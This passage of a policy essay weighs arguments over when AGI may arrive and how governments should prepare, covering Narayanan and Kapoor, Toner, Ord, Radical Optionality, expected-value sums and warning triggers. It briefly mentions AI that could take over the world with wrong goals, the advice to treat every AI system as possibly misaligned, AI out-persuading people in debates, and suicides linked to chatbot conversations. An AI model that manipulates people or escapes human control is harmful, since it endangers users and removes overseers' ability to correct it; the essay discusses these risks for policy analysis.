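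Claude Mythos Preview is a small example of the sudden arrival Cotra feared. Governments and software companies had to react to its hacking ability within weeks. It affected the rest of the economy much more slowly, as Narayanan would have predicted. An AI that emerged from a year of accelerating research could have the same uneven effect on a larger scale, with security problems appearing at once and most benefits taking years.

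Both sides have reason to want much better information from inside AI companies. Narayanan told Cotra that if no early warning came, the most likely reason would be that people had not done enough of the right measurement. METR's visit to Anthropic was the kind of measurement he meant, but Anthropic chose to allow it and decided what the public could read.

### The essay's own predictions

"AI as Normal Technology" predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams with simple automated tools. It made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor thought chance plays such a large part in both areas that skilled people are already close to the best possible performance.

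Alexander objected that the best human performance keeps improving. Someone writing in 1980 might have assumed that professional pundits marked the limit of forecasting. Researchers then identified "superforecasters", ordinary people who did much better, and later found ways to do better still by combining forecasts. Alexander saw no reason to place the limit at whatever people had achieved by 2025.

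In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens goes further and says events are already falsifying both predictions. Her evidence on forecasting comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments. The institute found that language models had overtaken the median member of the public but remained about 20% behind superforecasters. Its latest projection is that they will draw level by mid-2027. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still stands because it was about trained people and teams. Even a tie in 2027 would not refute it, though it would make a human ceiling seem much less likely.

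The blogger cites a 2025 persuasion experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates. But changing someone's opinion in a debate is much easier than getting them to act against their own interests. She also mentions suicides linked to conversations with chatbots, which are serious harms but can't show whether AI is more persuasive than a skilled human manipulator.

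Two broader predictions have fared worse. Narayanan and Kapoor thought there were "relatively few" real-world cognitive tasks on which AI could far surpass people, as it does in chess. Mathematical proof may now be one, and oliviahelens adds predicting protein shapes, where AI raised accuracy from about 40% to 90%. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected AI's role in AI research to grow gradually. It has grown without a single dramatic moment, as they said, but AI's share of one company's research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which is hard to call gradual.

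| Prediction in 2025 | Evidence by late 2026 | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI won't meaningfully beat trained people at geopolitical forecasting | Ahead of the median member of the public, about 20% behind superforecasters | Holding, but the gap is closing |
| AI won't meaningfully beat trained people at persuading others to act against their interests | GPT-4 won most debates in one experiment | No direct test |
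| AI can far surpass people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks | Riemann proof, protein shapes | Weaker, though "few" is vague |
| AI's role in AI research will grow gradually | Claude-led share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months | No single jump, but faster than "gradual" suggests |

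## Should governments prepare for AGI even if it is unlikely to come soon?

Governments should make preparations for AGI that have few downsides even if AGI is probably decades away, because they are worth having at almost any probability. Measures with large downsides, such as a licensing system or a pause, are harder to justify because whether they make sense depends heavily on how likely AGI is to come soon, which nobody can estimate well.

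One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an official could think AGI unlikely this decade and still prepare for it, because preparing too early wastes some money while preparing too late might allow irreversible harm. Homeowners similarly buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

### Even the sceptics' dates are close

Many sceptics now give dates that leave little time to spare, as Toner (2025) argued in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought human-level AI might be 10 or 20 years away. They wanted to start preparing at once because safety research and international agreements could take that long. Their opponents saw no sign that it would arrive within 30 years and thought preparation would be a waste. Toner considers this debate sensible for its time. In 2016, one writer wrote 8,500 words to justify a chance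 of just over 10% that advanced AI would arrive by 2036.

By 2025 many of the sceptics were saying AGI was 10 to 20 years away. If the preparations take a decade or two, they have to begin now, whichever side's forecast is right. Toner wants better ways of measuring and controlling AI, independent checks on developers and more technical expertise in government, but she doesn't want to keep powerful AI in a few hands. In another post that month, she called nonproliferation the wrong approach to misuse and recommended making the most of "adaptation buffers", the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread to everyone.

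Narayanan and Kapoor have not changed their forecasts as some other sceptics have. In a November 2025 joint statement with *AI 2027* authors, they expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Forecasters can also influence one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Toner's argument is strongest against an official who accepts 2040 as the date for AGI and concludes that nothing needs doing.

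The philosopher Dan Williams, who leans towards scepticism himself, made a related argument in November 2026. He breaks the belief in imminent superintelligence into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, superintelligence will quickly follow, and the world will change radically soon afterwards. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that these developments will be slower, more uneven and less extreme, not that AI is heading in a different direction. He knows of no conclusive argument for scepticism, so he thinks the chance that the believers are right should "weigh heavily on collective decision making".

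This fits Narayanan and Kapoor fairly well. They expect that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work. But they disagree about more than speed, because they consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

Agreement on where AI is heading is also of limited use to officials without agreement on timing. Two governments might both expect AI to do most cognitive work eventually, but they would need very different laws if one expected it in 2030 and the other in 2075. The agreement does justify starting early on anything that takes years to build and would be needed in every scenario.

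### Planning for a range of dates

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks governments shouldn't pick a date for AGI. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he points out that even people known for short timelines are very unsure. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* considers 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gives only a 27% chance that this will have happened by then, and a 10% chance that it won't happen until after 2050.

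Ord's median estimate is 2038 for the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the pace of scientific progress. He warns ministers against using the uncertainty to pick whichever date suits them. If a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of a nearby town can't ignore it just because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. Governments also can't wait for the uncertainty to go away, because it probably won't until the AI arrives.

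Ord therefore wants governments to do more to protect against an early arrival, but also to consider what happens if AGI comes late. He gives the example of chip export controls, which might slow China down in 2028. By 2035, however, Chinese companies would have had 13 years to build their own chip industry, and the controls could have helped them get ahead.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Broad Timelines* argued that most people should still focus on early dates, because an early arrival would be riskier and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. That is reasonable advice for a researcher choosing a project, but it suits governments less well because laws last much longer than research projects.

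### A calculation in invented units

The case for preparing early depends on the downsides of each measure if AGI turns out to be far away.

Suppose a measure costs 1 unit, averts a loss of 100 units if AGI is near, and achieves nothing otherwise. If the probability that AGI is near is *p*, the measure's expected benefit is 100*p* units, which exceeds its cost when *p* is above 1%.

Now suppose a different measure has the same cost and benefit but also does 20 units of harm when AGI is not near, perhaps by keeping useful products off the market. It pays only when

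100*p* > 1 + 20(1 − *p*)

which simplifies to 120*p* > 21, or a probability above 17.5%. The table shows the expected gain or loss from each measure, again in invented units.

| Probability that AGI is near | Harmless measure | Measure that does 20 units of harm if AGI is not near |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −0.5 | −20.4 |
| 2% | +1 | −18.6 |
| 10% | +9 | −9 |
| 30% | +29 | +15 |

Someone who puts the probability that AGI will come soon at 2% and someone who puts it at 30% should both adopt a harmless measure, and they don't need to settle their disagreement first. They would need to settle it before deciding on a harmful measure, because that decision depends on how likely AGI is.

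The answer also depends on what "near" means. Ord thinks there is about a 20% chance of transformative AI within five years, but only about 10% within three. On these invented numbers, he would approve the harmful measure if "near" meant five years and reject it if it meant three.

The example so far assumes that the measure works. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nonproliferation could make a catastrophe more likely by leaving society dependent on a single line of defence. Suppose that, if AGI is near, the harmful measure has a 40% chance of backfiring and adding 100 units to the loss instead of averting them. Its average benefit if AGI is near then falls from 100 units to 20, and it is worth adopting only if the probability that AGI is near exceeds 52.5%. Doubts about whether a restriction works can therefore matter as much as doubts about when AGI will arrive.

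### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the calculation

Narayanan and Kapoor would refuse to give *p* any value. They wrote in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules of the game, but forecasters of AI catastrophes have only their own judgment. The subtitle of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes such estimates as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification".

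Ignorance about AGI isn't a usable basis for a probability either. *Thoughts on short timelines*, an essay on a site about risks of extreme suffering, considers someone who knows nothing about AGI and so gives it a 10% chance within ten years. The same person could give 10% each to advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe and the collapse of the financial system. Anyone who gave 30 unrelated events a 10% chance each would have to be 96% sure that at least one would happen within ten years, which doesn't fit the historical record.

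The other numbers in the calculation are also disputed. Nobody can reliably measure the benefits people lose when a government restricts AI. Some people consider extinction almost infinitely bad, because it would prevent all future lives. If the loss in the example were a million units instead of 100, the calculation would favor the harmful measure at any probability above about 0.002%, and it would favor almost any restriction.

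These are good reasons to distrust a precise answer, but weaker reasons to dismiss the underlying worry. Aryeh Englander, a reader commenting on AI Snake Oil, accepted that the forecasts were unreliable but asked whether the uncertainty also applied to the other side of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that restrictive policies were "likely to increase x-risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparable. That is also a claim about probability, and they have no record of past cases to support it. Englander concluded only that ignorance doesn't show that restrictions are wrong, not that governments should adopt them.

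The page *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website similarly argues that not knowing when something will arrive is different from knowing that it is far away. It gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who correctly foresaw nuclear chain reactions but could not have known when somebody would build a bomb.

### Choosing without a probability

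Narayanan and Kapoor offer governments two rules in place of the calculation. The first, robustness, is to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. The second, value pluralism, is to prefer policies that people with very different values can accept, and to avoid limits on freedom that people could reasonably reject.

In the invented example, the harmless measure passes the robustness rule because it wastes at most 1 unit, while the other measure fails because it does real harm if AGI is not near. Anyone who thinks the probability that AGI is near is between 1% and 17.5% can use the rule to get the same answers as the calculation without estimating the exact probability.

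The rule works less well if the danger is likely. At a probability of 60%, the harmful measure would be worth 51 units on average, but officials following a strict robustness rule would still reject it because it does harm in the other 40% of cases. Doing nothing isn't robust either, since it turns out very badly if AGI is near. Officials who can't find an option that is safe in every case still have to decide which mistake would be worse, so they again need a rough judgment of likelihood.

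Value pluralism has a similar difficulty, because people can reasonably object both to limits on what companies may build and to bearing risks that those companies impose on them. Narayanan and Kapoor treat freedom from restriction as the default, as most liberal democracies do in ordinary cases, but someone who expects a catastrophe doesn't think this is an ordinary case.

### Radical optionality

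One proposal tries to avoid the harmful kind of measure altogether. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, advise governments to hold off on heavy regulation while quickly building the ability to regulate well later. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation. They start from four assumptions:

- AI could bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years.
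- Nobody knows what such AI could do or how best to manage it.
- Governments will inevitably have to oversee a technology with such large military uses.
- Building the institutions to do this takes years.

The argument depends most on its last assumption, that preparation takes time. A government can't quickly recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing or write good laws. If it begins only when the danger is obvious, it will act too late or clumsily, and Winter and Bullock think clumsy rules would hurt industry as well as the public. That gives people who dislike regulation a reason to support preparation.

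Many of their measures resemble the resilience policies that Narayanan and Kapoor favour: transparency, audits, whistleblower protection and more expertise in government. They also propose a reserve of private-sector experts whom officials could call on in an emergency, and voluntary security standards to stop spies from stealing models. They want developers to report sensitive information to the government confidentially. They estimate that a rule the Biden administration proposed but never finished would have required about five companies each to send an email every few months.

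They also want rules that regulators can update. The bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, legislators would have needed to pass another one to correct the threshold.

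Winter and Bullock's argument about spending is much less careful. Their April draft says governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital on keeping their options open. By May the wording was "an extraordinary amount", as quoted in Best Practice AI (2026). Winter and Bullock reason that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being useless, a 5% chance of improving the most important transition in history would justify its cost "a thousand times over".

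For that to be true, the benefit in the successful 5% of cases would have to be 20,000 times the cost. Some measures might achieve this, but Winter and Bullock don't show that a typical one would. The same reasoning would also support almost unlimited spending on preventing pandemics or nuclear war, and governments have limited money and political capital. A weaker argument is enough to justify hiring 100 good evaluators.

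Governments might also misuse the capacity they build. Winter and Bullock accept that officials with new powers may find reasons to use them. They deliberately left out broader emergency powers, citing the government's dispute with Anthropic as an example of how officials can turn such powers against a domestic company. Their other recommendations mostly produce information, which is harder to abuse than the power to close a company, though a detailed report about a model's dangers could also help an official who wanted to seize the model.

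In *Import AI 456*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark presented the proposal as a third way between regulating and not regulating (Clark, 2026). His company would benefit from light rules, so his interest in the plan is better evidence that it is politically feasible than that it is sufficient.

### What the two sides agreed

The joint statement of November 2025 supports the idea that governments can act before people agree on when AGI will arrive. It came out of a two-day workshop in July, where people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, then brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

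Besides transparency, audits and government expertise, Kapoor and his co-authors agreed on several policies:

- Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Developers should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, meaning that its goals might differ from the ones they intended, and should have other ways of controlling it.
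- Spreading AI through the economy is generally good.
- Governments should watch for rapid improvements in AI that a company keeps secret.

They also agreed to define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, so that it can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that if developers built and deployed this within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful. Their claim that slow diffusion matters more than the date of AGI therefore holds for weaker definitions of AGI, such as high scores across many tests, but not for strong AGI, which would by definition be good at the adapting that now slows diffusion down.

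The remaining dispute is mainly about whether strong AGI can be developed in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers could build it only by learning gradually from use in the real world. *AI 2027* expects automated research to produce it much sooner. Its authors' median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035, a few years later than the ones they had given in April. They also consider it much more important to give strong AGI the right goals than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

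Some of the shared predictions now seem outdated. The group expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The mathematical proofs of 2026 already make that look wrong, at least for mathematics, though a person worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. The group also wrote that AI before strong AGI would not be able to work alone for long periods, but six months later Narayanan and Kapoor themselves saw growing evidence that agents could do so on some tasks.

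A third prediction is now doubtful. The group thought that automating parts of AI research would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so". The doubling that METR found at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with that, though people may disagree about what counts as "dramatic".

Because both sides made these predictions, the misses don't directly show which side is right. But AI moved faster than expected in all three cases, which should make an official somewhat less confident in the slower forecasts. Other predictions aren't due yet. The group thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that at the end of 2029 AI might still fail at simple errands such as booking a flight.

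### What should make a government change its plan?

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to be ready to change course is useful only if officials know what to look for. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs. The joint statement reported ongoing work on measurements that would help tell its two futures apart.

A good trigger is something that one side expects and the other doesn't. Record benchmark scores don't qualify, because both sides predicted them. A government would learn more from the observations below.

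| Observation | Why it would matter | What a government could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI research keeps speeding up at several companies, and extra computing power doesn't explain it | Progress may be feeding on itself | Inspect the companies and prepare to use emergency powers |
| AI learns an unfamiliar job from a few examples | One of the main limits on diffusion is weakening | Speed up plans for job losses |
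| Companies let AI spend large sums or make major decisions without approval | People are handing over control | Restrict what AI may control |
| Hours of AI use rise sharply in hospitals, law firms and clerical work | Institutions are adapting faster than expected | Expand support for workers and update sector rules |

Returning to the invented example shows how a trigger can help. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that AGI is near, which is too low to justify the harmful measure. A particular warning sign would appear 80% of the time if AGI were near and 10% of the time if it weren't. If the sign appears, the probability rises to

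(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

which is well above the 17.5% threshold. The official can avoid the harm by waiting for the sign and then acting. If the sign appeared 30% of the time when AGI wasn't near, however, the probability would rise only to about 12%, and the measure still wouldn't pay. Officials who distrust the exact numbers can still use the lesson, which is to choose signs that rarely give false alarms.

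Waiting also has a downside. If the delay meant that the measure averted only 60 units of loss instead of 100, the threshold would rise to about 26%, and acting on the sign would still be worthwhile, but only barely.

A trigger also has to come early enough for governments to act. Anthropic's models began improving faster around October 2025, but the public did not learn of METR's findings until November 2026. An agency that needed three years to hire and train evaluators could not have responded in time, even if officials had understood the first signs immediately.

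Measures with long lead times therefore have to begin before any trigger, and many of these, such as hiring experts and repairing hospital software, do little harm if AGI is far away. A government can impose some of the most harmful measures quickly. Anthropic switched off two models within hours of the order in June 2026, so officials did not need to restrict such models years in advance, but they did need a law specifying when they could give such an order and people who could judge whether the danger was real.

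This approach fails when a decision can't be reversed, as when a developer publishes the weights of a highly capable model. A warning a month later is of little use, so the model has to be checked before release.

Governments also need to know when to end their preparations. Winter and Bullock accept that most of their measures would be redundant if AI progress levelled off and it became clear that transformative AI was not coming. Any restriction activated by a trigger should lapse unless officials can show that the reason for it remains. Otherwise, a restriction imposed because of a false alarm could harm the public for years.
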